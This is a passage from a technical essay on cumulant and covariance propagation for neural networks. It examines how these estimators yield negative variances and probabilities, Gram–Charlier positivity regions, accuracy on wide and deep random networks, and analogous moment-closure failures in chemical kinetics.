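$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nE\bigl[(T_i-S_i)^2\bigr],$$

and the estimator obtains each term from

$$E[(T_i-S_i)^2]=(E[T_i]-E[S_i])^2+\mathrm{Var}(T_i)+\mathrm{Var}(S_i)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(T_i,S_i).$$

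Wu and colleagues get the covariance by stacking the two networks into one. Each weight matrix of the combined network has the teacher's weights in one block, the student's in another, and zeros elsewhere. The combined input is two copies of the same Gaussian vector, so its covariance matrix consists of four identity blocks. Order-two propagation through this network gives all the means, variances and covariances in the formula.

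The starting matrix is positive semidefinite, so by the proof above the estimated loss cannot be negative. It is also above zero unless the teacher's last hidden layer contributes only a linear function of its inputs. The estimate for output $i$ is at least $\sum_jw_{ij}^2r_j$, where $j$ runs over the neurons in the teacher's last hidden layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to the output, and $r_j$ is that neuron's separate variance. No choice of student can reduce this sum. For networks with one ReLU hidden layer and random output weights, a student identical to the teacher has an estimated loss of about 53% of the teacher's average output variance.

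The error also moves the point at which the loss is lowest. Suppose the teacher computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and the student computes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where training can adjust $a$. The true loss is $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$, with its minimum at $a=1$. The estimated loss is

$$\tfrac12-\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\right)a+\tfrac12a^2,$$

with its minimum at $a=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\approx0.82$. Gradient descent on the estimate would therefore train a perfect student to shrink its output by 18%. The true loss at that point is only about 0.017, but the estimated loss is 0.165.

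In the experiment, the teacher had width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. Before training, the inputs to a teacher neuron and a student neuron in the first hidden layer typically have a correlation of around $1/4$, so the truncated covariance of the neurons' outputs is too low by about 0.005. If training makes the two neurons match, the error grows to 0.091 for inputs of variance 1, so the approximation gets worse as the student improves.

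After 256 gradient steps, distillation with cumulant propagation worked well but slightly less efficiently than ordinary stochastic gradient descent with comparable computation. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because their guarantees cover random networks and not partly trained ones. They also point out that their loss estimate is deterministic but biased, whereas the random errors in an unbiased sampled loss can average out over many steps. They do not measure how much of the bias comes from the truncated covariances.

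## Probability estimates below zero and above one

Covariance propagation with dense tracking can produce a negative probability in logical circuits, whose nodes are true or false, even though it never produces a negative variance.

### Logic as arithmetic

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, logical operations can be written as arithmetic. "$a$ AND $b$" is the product $ab$, and "NOT $a$" is $1-a$. The other operations follow from these two. For example, "$a$ OR $b$" is $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, and exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is, is $a+b-2ab$. If the inputs are fair coins, each has mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $\tfrac14$ instead of the Gaussian's 0 and 1, but the order-two rules for sums and products stay the same. Since the output is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability that it is true.

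Christiano and colleagues propose estimating this probability as a test problem for heuristic estimators. Sampling is impractical when the probability is tiny, because telling $2^{-256}$ from $2^{-512}$ takes about $2^{256}$ samples. They report that cumulant propagation often gives values outside the range from 0 to 1 on such circuits. They believe this is closely connected to the method's negative estimates for squares, but do not develop the link.

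Any variable $b$ that takes only the values 0 and 1 satisfies $b^2=b$, so the probability that $b$ is true is also the average of $b^2$. A negative probability estimate is therefore, like a negative variance, a negative estimate for the average of a square. Similarly, $1-b=(1-b)^2$, so a probability estimate above one is a negative estimate for the average of $(1-b)^2$. For a circuit, $b^2=b$ can be proved one gate at a time. If $a^2=a$ and $c^2=c$, then $(ac)^2=ac$ for an AND gate and $(1-a)^2=1-2a+a^2=1-a$ for a NOT gate. An estimator that respected these short proofs would always return a probability between 0 and 1.

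### Three exclusive events

Suppose exactly one of three events $A$, $B$ and $C$ happens, each with probability $\tfrac13$. We use the same letters for the variables that equal 1 when the events happen and 0 otherwise. The probability that all three happen is 0, but treating them as independent gives $\left(\tfrac13\right)^3=\tfrac1{27}$.

Each pair has covariance $0-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=-\tfrac19$, and each variance is $\tfrac13-\tfrac19=\tfrac29$. Suppose an order-two estimator starts with these exact values and computes $D=AB$, then $E=CD$, then $F=1-E$.

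1. The mean of $D$ is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13-\tfrac19=0$, which is correct.
2. The covariance of $C$ with $D$ is $\sigma_{CA}\mu_B+\sigma_{CB}\mu_A=-\tfrac1{27}-\tfrac1{27}=-\tfrac2{27}$. The true covariance is 0, because $D$ is always 0. The error comes from dropping the third cumulant $\kappa(A,B,C)=\tfrac2{27}$.
3. The mean of $E$ is $\mu_C\mu_D+\sigma_{CD}=0-\tfrac2{27}=-\tfrac2{27}$.
4. The mean of $F$, the probability that the three events do not all happen, is $1+\tfrac2{27}=\tfrac{29}{27}$.

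The cruder estimate, which assumes that every gate's inputs are independent, always stays between 0 and 1 because AND multiplies two numbers in that range and NOT subtracts one such number from 1. It can still be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues give a circuit with three input bits for which it returns $\tfrac{30}{64}$ when the true probability is $\tfrac14$, because the last gate combines two nodes that share an input.

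The estimate that used the covariances has an error of $\tfrac2{27}$, twice that of the independent guess, even though every covariance it used was correct. An estimator that tracked only the covariance between $A$ and $B$ would have returned 0, because it would get the mean of $D$ right and then take the covariance of $C$ with $D$ to be zero. Including each of the other two covariances lowers the estimate by $\tfrac1{27}$.

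Including covariances can also improve an estimate for the same three events. The probability that at least one of them happens is 1. Treating them as independent gives $1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^3=\tfrac{19}{27}$, and including the exact covariances raises the estimate to $\tfrac{25}{27}$.

The example extends to higher orders. For $n$ mutually exclusive events of probability $p$, the logarithm that generates the joint cumulants is $\log\bigl(1+p\sum_i(e^{t_i}-1)\bigr)$. Expanding it gives

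$$\kappa(A_1,\dots,A_n)=(-1)^{n-1}(n-1)!\,p^n.$$

Consider an estimator that uses the exact cumulants up to order $K$ to estimate the probability that $K+1$ mutually exclusive events, each with probability $p$, all happen. The true probability is 0 and the estimator omits only the cumulant of order $K+1$, so the estimate is minus that cumulant, or $(-1)^{K+1}K!\,p^{K+1}$. This is negative whenever $K$ is even, and its magnitude is $K!$ times the probability if the events were independent.

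| $K$ | Exclusive events | Treated as independent | With exact cumulants up to order $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of probability 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 of probability 1/3 | 1/27 | −2/27 |
| 3 | 4 of probability 1/4 | 1/256 | 6/256 |
| 4 | 5 of probability 1/5 | 1/3,125 | −24/3,125 |

### A contradiction with two coins

No finite circuit of fair coins produces a probability of exactly $\tfrac13$, but two coins are enough for a negative estimate. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be fair coins, and let the circuit compute

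$$\bigl((z_1\text{ AND }z_2)\text{ AND NOT }z_1\bigr)\text{ AND NOT }z_2,$$

which is never true. At order two, $z_1z_2$ has mean $\tfrac14$ and covariance $\tfrac18$ with each coin. Multiplying it by $1-z_1$ gives a mean of $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12-\tfrac18=0$, which is correct. The covariance of this product with $1-z_2$ comes out as $-\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac12=-\tfrac1{16}$, and the last gate adds that to a mean of zero. The estimated probability of the contradiction is therefore $-\tfrac1{16}$, and its negation, which is true for every input, gets a probability of $\tfrac{17}{16}$.

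The estimate depends on the order of the gates. If the circuit first computes "$z_1$ AND NOT $z_1$" and "$z_2$ AND NOT $z_2$" and then joins the results, both results have mean 0 and their estimated covariance is 0, so the final estimate is exact. A short proof shows that the two circuits compute the same function of the coins, but covariance propagation gives them different probabilities.

### Why a valid covariance matrix does not help

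The covariance matrix of $A$, $B$ and $C$ is positive semidefinite because these are actual events. Its eigenvalues are $0$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac13$, and one is zero because $A+B+C$ is always 1. A Gaussian vector $(G_A,G_B,G_C)$ with the same means and covariances also exists. The average of $G_AG_BG_C$ is exactly $-\tfrac2{27}$, so the order-two estimate is correct for this Gaussian vector.

The Gaussian variables can take values other than 0 and 1. Each has mean $\tfrac13$ and standard deviation about 0.47, so it is below zero about 24% of the time. The product of the three is negative when exactly one of them is negative, which is impossible for events. The tracked statistics already determine that the probability of all three events is zero, because the probability of $A$ and $B$ together is $\tfrac19-\tfrac19=0$ and adding a third condition cannot change it.

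The estimate can be negative even when the events are not mutually exclusive. If three events each have probability $p$ and each pair occurs together with probability $q$, the order-two estimate of the probability that all three occur is $3pq-2p^3$. This is negative whenever $q$ is less than two thirds of $p^2$, where $p^2$ is the probability that a pair would occur together if the events were independent.

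The estimator also gives two different answers for the same quantity. Since $E^2=E$, both should have the same mean. The estimate for $E$ is about $-0.07$, but its estimated variance is $\tfrac{25}{729}$, so if the circuit multiplied $E$ by itself, the estimated mean of the product would be $\left(\tfrac2{27}\right)^2+\tfrac{25}{729}=\tfrac{29}{729}$, or about 0.04. Checking the sign of every variance and of every square computed by the circuit would therefore not detect the negative estimate for $E$.

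Trying to prevent this by calculating each variance from the mean can produce an impossible covariance matrix. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the estimated variance of $D$ changes from $\tfrac7{81}$ to the correct value of 0. But the covariance of $C$ with $D$ is still $-\tfrac2{27}$, which is wrong because a variable with zero variance has zero covariance with every other variable. The incorrect variance had concealed this error. With the variance corrected, the estimated variance of $C+2D$ is $\tfrac29-\tfrac8{27}=-\tfrac2{27}$.

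### Rare events in networks

The same problem can arise when estimating the probability that a neural network produces a rare output. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU in their random networks with a threshold function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. They ran the $K=3$ algorithm on networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers followed by the threshold layer.

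The skewness correction from the earlier ReLU example shows how the estimate can become negative. Let $Z$ have mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant $\kappa_3$, and let $f(z)$ be 1 for $z>t$ and 0 otherwise. Its Hermite coefficients are

$$\hat f_0=1-\Phi(t),\qquad \hat f_k=\int_t^\infty \mathrm{He}_k(z)\,\phi(z)\,dz=\mathrm{He}_{k-1}(t)\,\phi(t)\quad(k\ge1),$$

with $\Phi$ and $\phi$ as before. The integral is easy because the derivative of $\mathrm{He}_{k-1}\phi$ is $-\mathrm{He}_k\phi$. With $\mathrm{He}_2(t)=t^2-1$, the Gaussian term and the skewness correction give

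$$P(Z>t)\approx 1-\Phi(t)+\frac{\kappa_3}{6}(t^2-1)\,\phi(t).$$

At $t=3$, the Gaussian term is 0.00135 and $\phi(3)$ is about 0.00443, so

$$P(Z>3)\approx0.00135+0.0059\,\kappa_3.$$

The estimated probability of exceeding 3 is negative when $\kappa_3$ is below about $-0.23$, so the estimated probability of staying at or below 3 exceeds one. As with the ReLU neuron, the correction has the right sign but is too large. It is linear in $\kappa_3$, and the Gaussian term it is subtracted from is small.

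The rarer the event, the less skewness this takes.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Gaussian probability | Estimate is negative if $\kappa_3$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | −0.84 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | −0.095 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | −0.048 |

For a high threshold $t$, the limit on skewness is close to $-6/t^3$. Any negative skewness, however slight, therefore produces a negative probability estimate for a sufficiently rare event. Third cumulants shrink as a random network gets wider, which helps at a fixed threshold but not if the threshold rises at the same time.

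The $K=3$ algorithm also includes a fourth-cumulant correction, which adds about $0.0033\,\kappa_4$ at $t=3$. A positive $\kappa_4$ therefore offsets some of the effect of negative skewness, while a negative $\kappa_4$ lowers the estimate further. If $\kappa_4$ is below about $-0.41$, the estimate is negative even with no skewness. For the uniform variable from earlier, with $\kappa_4=-1.2$, the estimate is about $-0.0026$. The true probability is 0, since the variable never exceeds 1.74.

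Even with the correct fourth cumulant, a probability estimate may fall outside the range from zero to one. Let $S$ be the sum of 50 independent squared standard Gaussians, and let $Z=(50-S)/10$. Then $Z$ has mean 0, variance 1, $\kappa_3=-0.4$ and $\kappa_4=0.24$, and it exceeds 3 when $S$ is below 20.

| Terms included | Estimate of $P(Z>3)$ |
|---|---|
| Gaussian only | 0.001350 |
| Adding $\kappa_3$ | −0.001014 |
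| Adding $\kappa_4$ | −0.000216 |
| Adding $\kappa_3^2$ | −0.000039 |
| Exact | 0.000047 |

In this example, each correction brings the estimate closer to the exact value, although three of the four estimates are impossible. In the example with three exclusive events, the impossible estimate was less accurate than the possible one.

Unlike covariance propagation, the $K=3$ algorithm estimates the same average for a threshold function and its square. It expands the square of the activation function separately, but a threshold function equals its own square, so both expansions have the same Hermite coefficients. With skewness alone, the estimated probability $p$ and the estimated average square in the example are both $-0.001014$, so the estimated variance, $p-p^2$, is also negative.

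The expansion can produce invalid probabilities however the cumulants are estimated. One of the baselines that Wu and colleagues tested estimates the mean, variance and third cumulant by sampling and then applies the same expansion, so it can also return negative probabilities. Another fits a Gaussian to the sampled mean and variance, which always gives a probability between 0 and 1 but ignores skewness. On random networks, cumulant propagation was the most accurate of the methods over much of the rare-event range, so the expansion can still be useful even though it can return negative estimates.

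### The negative regions of Gram–Charlier densities

Statisticians have long known that these expansions can be negative. The tail formula, with its fourth-cumulant term, is the area to the right of $t$ under the curve

$$g(z)=\phi(z)\left[1+\frac{s}{6}(z^3-3z)+\frac{k}{24}(z^4-6z^2+3)\right],$$

where $s$ is the skewness and $k$ the excess kurtosis, which equal $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ for a variable of variance 1. This is the truncated Gram–Charlier density from the ReLU example, with a kurtosis term added. Its total area is 1 and it has the intended mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, but nothing prevents the bracket from being negative. The Edgeworth version adds a further term, $\tfrac{s^2}{72}\mathrm{He}_6(z)$, which produces the $\kappa_3^2$ row in the previous table.

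When skewness is the only correction, the bracket is a cubic, so it is negative in one tail unless $s=0$. *Field Theory of Bayesian Rate Estimation* (2025) puts the crossing point at roughly $(6/|s|)^{1/3}$ standard deviations from the mean and treats the approximation as valid within about one standard deviation. The formula for the crossing point keeps only the cubic term, so for $s=-0.4$ it gives 2.5, while the exact crossing is at about 2.9.

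Adding kurtosis makes a non-negative density possible, but only for some values. Jondeau and Rockinger (1999), in *Estimating Gram-Charlier Expansions with Positivity Constraints*, built on numerical work by Barton and Dennis from 1952 to trace the boundary. On the boundary, the bracket just touches zero at some point $z$, so the bracket and its derivative are both zero there. These two equations are linear in $s$ and $k$, and solving them gives

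$$s=-\frac{24(z^3-3z)}{d},\qquad k=\frac{72(z^2-1)}{d},\qquad d=z^6-3z^4+9z^2+9.$$

Values of $z$ with $|z|\ge\sqrt3$ trace the edge of the permitted region. At $z=-3$, for example, $d=576$, so $s=0.75$ and $k=1$.

| Excess kurtosis $k$ | Largest permitted $\lvert s\rvert$ |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | None |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.02 |
| 2.45 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 |
| Above 4 | None |

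The excess kurtosis must lie between 0 and 4, and the absolute skewness cannot exceed about 1.05. Jondeau and Rockinger, citing Barton and Dennis, add that the Edgeworth version is non-negative over a smaller range.

Kim, Lee and Choi (2026), in *A Separation Method for Quartic Positivity and the Valid Region of Gram-Charlier*, give a closed form for the region. Kwon had already published one, in 2019 and 2022, but it involved nested roots and trigonometric functions. In terms of skewness and excess kurtosis, the newer conditions for a strictly positive density are $0<k<4$ and

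$$s^2+k^2<\frac{k}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{k^2+4k+2s^2},$$
$$k^3+12k^2+3ks^2+12s^2<\sqrt2\,\bigl(k^2+4k+2s^2\bigr)^{3/2},$$

together with the Gaussian itself, at $s=k=0$. (The paper's final display misprints one exponent, and these inequalities follow the line before it.)

The Gram–Charlier density is nonnegative for a much smaller set of skewness $s$ and excess kurtosis $k$ values than real distributions can have. Real distributions need only satisfy $k\ge s^2-2$. For example, they can have $s=1$ and $k=0$, but the Gram–Charlier density with these values is negative in its left tail. A negative density is therefore not evidence that the tracked cumulants are wrong. It does mean that some range of values gets a negative probability, though not necessarily the range of interest.

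The estimated density can also be negative when the distribution is close to Gaussian. Near $s=k=0$, the largest skewness that keeps the density non-negative is roughly $k^{3/4}$, where $k$ is the excess kurtosis. For a standardized sum of $n$ independent copies of a skewed variable, skewness shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and excess kurtosis like $1/n$, so this limit shrinks like $n^{-3/4}$, faster than the skewness itself. The sum of 50 squares has $|s|=0.4$ and $k=0.24$, which exceeds the limit of about 0.30 at that kurtosis, and longer sums exceed their limits too. In wide random networks, however, the third and fourth cumulants shrink at the same rate, so when the fourth is positive, the skewness eventually falls within the limit as width grows.

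Jondeau and Rockinger fitted the expansion to prices of options on the exchange rate between the French franc and the German mark on 25 April 1997, a few days after President Chirac dissolved the National Assembly. The unconstrained fit gave skewness and kurtosis outside the region, so the density was negative in places. Rockinger and Jondeau (2002) later described the region as too small to represent financial returns correctly.

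Keeping more terms lets the density take more shapes but makes the valid region harder to find. *The valid regions of Gram–Charlier densities with high-order cumulants* computes this region numerically by semidefinite programming for expansions beyond the fourth order. This is feasible because the bracket is still a polynomial in one variable, which is nonnegative exactly when it is a sum of squares.

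## Whether invalid estimates are also inaccurate

An invalid estimate is always wrong, by at least its distance from the nearest possible value. If an estimator gives a probability of −0.01, the error is at least 0.01. An invalid estimate may still be more accurate than a valid one. In the earlier example with 50 squared Gaussians, the impossible tail probability of −0.000039 is about 15 times closer to the true value of 0.000047 than the Gaussian estimate of 0.001350 is. Learning how validity and accuracy are related in general requires tests where the true answer is known.

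### Accuracy on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues ran the largest such test. They tried their algorithms on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, at truncation orders from 1 to 4, with five sets of random weights for each setting. To get the true averages, they ran each network on $2^{34}$ random inputs (about 17 billion). They divided every mean squared error by the variance of the network's output. In these units, sampling with $N$ inputs has an error of exactly $1/N$, so an algorithm with an error of $10^{-6}$ is as accurate as a million samples.

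They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the mean squared error at truncation order $K$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows. Sampling needs about $n^K$ inputs to match this, with about $n^2$ operations for each, so its total number of operations grows like $n^{K+2}$. The number of operations grows like $n^{K+1}$ for the basic algorithm and, from $K=3$, like $n^K$ for the factorised version.

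The proof goes through the network layer by layer. It first bounds the true cumulants, which shrink as the network gets wider, and then shows that the error in each estimated cumulant is at most of order $n^{-K/2}$. No step requires the estimates to belong to a distribution. The error therefore falls at this rate even though, by Marcinkiewicz's theorem, the cumulants that the algorithm assumes at $K\ge3$ generally belong to no distribution, however wide the network is.

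The theorem does not cover ReLU, because ReLU is not a polynomial, but in the experiments with four hidden layers the error followed $1/n^K$ closely once the width was large. At width 256, the factorised algorithms were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations when the network had 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate when it had 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, were similar to those for ReLU. When compared by running time instead of operations, the algorithms often do worse than sampling, which ARC attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimised for the hardware.

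With 8 hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers $L$ like $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree. By this scaling, doubling the depth at $K=4$ multiplies the error by about 16. It also multiplies the compute the factorised algorithm needs by about 4. For sampling, doubling the depth only doubles the compute and leaves the error the same.

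At small widths, raising $K$ can increase the error, and some errors are very large. The published plots omit results with an error above 10, which is ten times the error of a single random sample. Invalid variances may contribute, but the algorithm could fail at these widths without them. When the activation function is not a polynomial, Wu and colleagues expect their expansion to be an asymptotic series that does not converge at any fixed width. A fixed number of terms would become accurate as $n$ grows, but adding terms at a fixed $n$ could help or hurt. We can't separate these two possible causes using the error figures alone.

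### Estimates that are valid and inaccurate

One of their experiments comes close to a controlled test of validity. They reran the algorithms without the separate treatment of variances and, for odd $K$, without the extra total of cumulants of order $K+1$. At $K=2$, this version takes each neuron's variance, like the covariances, from the first term of the Hermite series. The resulting matrix is still positive semidefinite (see the section on covariance matrices), so every mean and covariance matrix in the run belongs to a real distribution, as in the full algorithm.

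Yet the error of this version, as mentioned earlier, does not fall as the width grows. For a ReLU neuron whose input has mean zero and variance 1, the ablated version gives an output variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27% too low. The variance passed to the second layer is too low by the same proportion. A second-layer neuron with a mean input of zero has a mean output proportional to the standard deviation of its input, so its estimated mean output is about 14% too low. This calculation does not depend on the width, so making the network wider does not reduce the error.

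Deep networks are a second case. When ARC announced a public contest to improve on its algorithms, one reason it gave was that they break down as depth grows. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) examines this failure in networks with 32 layers of width 256. It is one contestant's analysis, and an AI model wrote both the code and the draft, but its experiments test separately questions that the published error curves don't distinguish.

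Covariance propagation with dense tracking never produces a negative variance, but on 40 of the contest networks its mean squared error was about 39 times that of Henry's sampling method. To see where the error came from, Henry gave a single layer the true means and covariances of its inputs. The error after that layer was $1.16\times10^{-6}$, about a fiftieth of the error of the full 32-layer run. Ignoring the higher cumulants adds little error in any one layer, but the error builds up over many layers.

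Henry then reset parts of the running estimate to their true values at every layer.

| Reset to the truth at every layer | Mean squared error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| Means | $1.64\times10^{-6}$ |
| Variances | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| Whole covariance matrix | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |

Correcting the means removes nearly all of the error, but correcting the covariance matrix makes the final estimate worse, even though the true covariance matrix is necessarily valid. Henry attributes this to errors in the covariances partly cancelling errors in the means, so that correcting only the covariances leaves more of the error from the means in the result. Similarly, corrections calculated from the true third and fourth cumulants reduced the error in the means after a single layer from $2.7\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-8}$, but when Henry applied such corrections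 throughout the run, the final error rose from $6.3\times10^{-5}$ to $8.8\times10^{-5}$.

A short calculation suggests why errors in the means persist. If the estimated mean input of a ReLU neuron is off by a small amount $e$, its estimated mean output is off by about $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)\,e$, where $\Phi$ is again the Gaussian distribution function. The next layer's weights have variance $2/n$, so the average squared error in the means is multiplied by twice the average of $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)^2$. If all the means are zero, this factor is $\tfrac12$, so each layer halves the squared error. If the means are many standard deviations from zero, about half the neurons pass the error on in full and the rest block it, so the factor is about 1. In a very wide random network, the means are zero in the first layer, but by layer 32 a typical mean is about six standard deviations from zero. The late layers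 therefore preserve almost all of the error from earlier layers and add new errors.

A correction fitted to the method's own accumulated errors did help. Henry ran the estimator forward on 40 training networks and, layer by layer, chose a total of 512 coefficients to bring the running estimate closer to the truth. On networks outside the training set, the correction reduced the error by a factor of about 8, though sampling remained better. The correction adjusts means, variances and covariances by linear formulas, which do not in themselves keep a covariance matrix positive semidefinite, so the corrected estimates are not guaranteed to be valid.

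### Why violations should be rare in wide networks

The size of the cumulants suggests how often invalid estimates occur in random networks. Wu and colleagues prove, again for polynomial activation functions, that a typical cumulant of order $r$ of a layer's inputs is at most of order $n^{(1-r)/2}$, or $n^{(2-r)/2}$ if each neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times. For a single neuron, the third and fourth cumulants are therefore typically at most of order $1/n$, and the fifth and sixth at most of order $1/n^2$.

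The violations in the earlier sections needed much larger cumulants than this. For a symmetric variable with variance 1, the default $\kappa_6=0$ conflicts with the lower cumulants only if $\kappa_4$ is below about −0.62 or above about 9.62. The estimated second moment of a ReLU neuron can be negative at a smaller skewness if the neuron is rarely active. If the skewness is $-1/256$, a plausible value at width 256, an estimate that corrects for skewness alone is negative only when the neuron's mean input is more than about 11 standard deviations below zero. In the fourth hidden layer of a very wide network, a typical mean is about 1.2 standard deviations from zero, so such neurons practically never occur.

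They are not so unusual at layer 32, where the typical distance is six standard deviations. If the skewness were still $-1/256$, around 3% of the neurons would be past the limit. But for an input of variance 1, the estimated second moment of such a neuron would be at most about $4\times10^{-34}$ below zero. The true value is also practically zero, and the difference would have no noticeable effect on later layers.

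Variances close to zero, which can do as much harm as negative ones, should be rare in wide networks for a similar reason. The variance of a second-layer neuron's input is roughly a fixed number times the average of the squares of $n$ standard Gaussians, one for each incoming weight. Its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ of its mean, or 9% at width 256. At width 4 it is 71%, so a variance near zero is not unusual.

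All this is inference, because Wu and colleagues measured errors, and a mean squared error does not show how many variances were negative during the computation. Their bounds on the cumulants also cover only polynomial activation functions. For ReLU, whose Hermite coefficients are undefined at a variance of zero, they say that a proof would need much better control over the variances than they have. The inference may also not hold for trained networks. According to ARC, specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network, and nothing then keeps them to order $1/n$.

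The rare-event test with a threshold of 3 gives some indirect evidence about invalid outputs. Wu and colleagues used 205 random seeds and sorted the results into seven groups by true probability. The $K=3$ algorithm needed about as much computation as sampling with 5,695 inputs.

Estimating a small probability $p$ from $N$ samples gives a typical relative error of $1/\sqrt{Np}$. This error reaches 100% at $p=1/N$, and for smaller probabilities it is more accurate to answer zero every time. When $p$ is 100 times smaller than $1/N$, sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%, while the algorithm's error was less than 30%. The algorithm was more accurate than all the alternatives until $p$ was almost 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$. Below that, no method was much better than answering zero.

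A negative estimate of a probability always has a relative error above 100%. The 30% figure is the root mean square error relative to the typical probability in the group, so the squared errors add up to less than 9% of the sum of the squared probabilities. The cases with negative estimates can therefore account for at most 9% of that sum. Very small probabilities contribute little to it, so a fair number of them could have negative estimates, but nearly all the larger probabilities in the group must have positive ones. In the extreme tail, where the error is close to 100%, this argument gives no useful limit.

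### Chemical reactions with few molecules

Chemists have used the zero-cumulant default for much longer, and on problems where the cumulants are not small. When a cell contains only a few molecules of some kind, their number fluctuates randomly. The chemical master equation, the standard description, gives the probability of each possible number of molecules over time. Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2017), in *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics*, explain that exact solutions exist only for the simplest systems, and that simulating every reaction soon becomes too slow. An alternative is to track only the first few moments. The equation for each moment usually involves the next higher moment, so the method needs a closure, a rule that supplies the first missing moment.

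A reaction simple enough to solve exactly shows what can go wrong. Molecules appear one at a time at a constant rate $b$ and vanish in pairs. When $x$ molecules are present, pairs vanish at the rate $c\,x(x-1)$. Let $r=b/c$, and let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of $x$. Once the system has settled, the equations for the first two moments give

$$E[x(x-1)]=\frac r2,\qquad E[x(x-1)(x-2)]=\frac{r(2m-1)}4.$$

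Both are exact, but they contain three unknown moments. With $K=2$, the zero-cumulant default supplies the missing equation by setting the third cumulant to zero, which chemists call the normal closure. The mean must then satisfy

$$m(2m-1)(m-1)=r\left(m-\tfrac54\right).$$

For $r$ between about 0.22 and 5.96, this equation has no solution with $m\ge0$. At $r=2$, its only solution has a mean of −0.84 molecules and a variance of −0.56. If the system starts empty, the estimated mean rises to about 0.43, turns negative soon after time $0.5/c$ and then falls without limit rather than settling at −0.84. The true mean settles at 1.16.

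Dense tracking at order two did not have this problem in circuits with Gaussian inputs. The difference is that $x$ must be a whole number. For a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average of $x(x-1)$ is $v+m^2-m$. If $m$ is between 0 and 1, this is negative exactly when $v$ is less than $m(1-m)$, the smallest variance possible for a whole-number variable with that mean. The estimator then uses a negative rate for the pair reaction. The random timing of reactions adds to the variance in proportion to their rate, so a negative rate reduces the variance and can make it negative.

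Other closures take the third moment from a distribution whose values cannot be negative. The log-normal closure uses a log-normal distribution with the estimated mean and variance, so the third moment is $(E[x^2]/m)^3$. The gamma closure does the same with a gamma distribution, whose third cumulant is $2v^2/m$. All three closures can be checked against the exact mean for this reaction, $\sqrt{r/2}\;I_0(\sqrt{8r})/I_1(\sqrt{8r})$, where $I_0$ and $I_1$ are modified Bessel functions. Each table entry gives the settled mean, with the variance in brackets.

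| $r$ | Exact | Zero third cumulant | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.16 (0.82) | None | 1.36 (0.51) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| 8 | 2.14 (1.57) | 2.00 (2.00) | 2.26 (1.16) | 2.22 (1.30) |
| 50 | 5.13 (3.81) | 5.10 (4.07) | 5.18 (3.30) | 5.16 (3.51) |

How often a closure gives valid answers is a poor guide to how accurate those answers are. At $r=2$, the log-normal and gamma closures give valid answers where the zero-cumulant default gives none, but their means are 17% and 13% too high and their variances are even less accurate. At $r=8$, all three closures give valid answers, with errors of similar size. At $r=50$, the default has the most accurate mean and variance of the three.

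Numerical studies of more complicated reactions suggest the same. In *Validity conditions for moment closure approximations in stochastic chemical kinetics* (2014), Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima found that, for systems with a single stable state, the normal closure works only if the average numbers of molecules are above some threshold. Below it, the variances can turn negative, or the final estimate can depend on where the calculation started. (In the pair reaction, the threshold at $r\approx5.96$ corresponds to a true mean of about 1.9.) For systems that oscillate or switch between two states, the averages must also be below an upper limit.

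A year later, *Comparison of different moment-closure approximations for stochastic chemical kinetics* compared the normal closure with three others, including the log-normal. The normal closure gave possible values, such as positive means and variances, over a considerably larger range of conditions than the others. Where all four closures gave possible values, they were about equally accurate. The pair reaction at $r=2$ is an exception to the ranking by range, since there the log-normal closure gives possible values and the normal closure does not, but it fits the finding about accuracy well.

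Bronstein and Koeppl (2018), in *A variational approach to moment-closure approximations*, derive the closure equations in a way that helps explain both kinds of failure. At each step, their method lets an approximate distribution evolve for an instant according to the true reactions, then replaces the result with the member of a chosen family that best matches its tracked moments. They call this a greedy algorithm because each fit minimises the error at that instant and ignores the effect on later ones. A method can therefore have a valid distribution at every step and still become increasingly inaccurate, as covariance propagation does in a deep network.

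On this view, some of the unphysical results come from choosing a family defined on the wrong set of values, such as Gaussians for whole numbers of molecules. Mixtures of Poisson distributions, which are defined on the whole numbers, removed the runaway estimates that are common in small systems. Other problems remained even with a suitable family. Bronstein and Koeppl also point out that their derivation does not require the fitted function to be a probability distribution. They are willing to let it go negative in some perhaps negligible region if that makes the family more flexible, giving up some validity in the hope of a better fit.

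### Light passing through atoms

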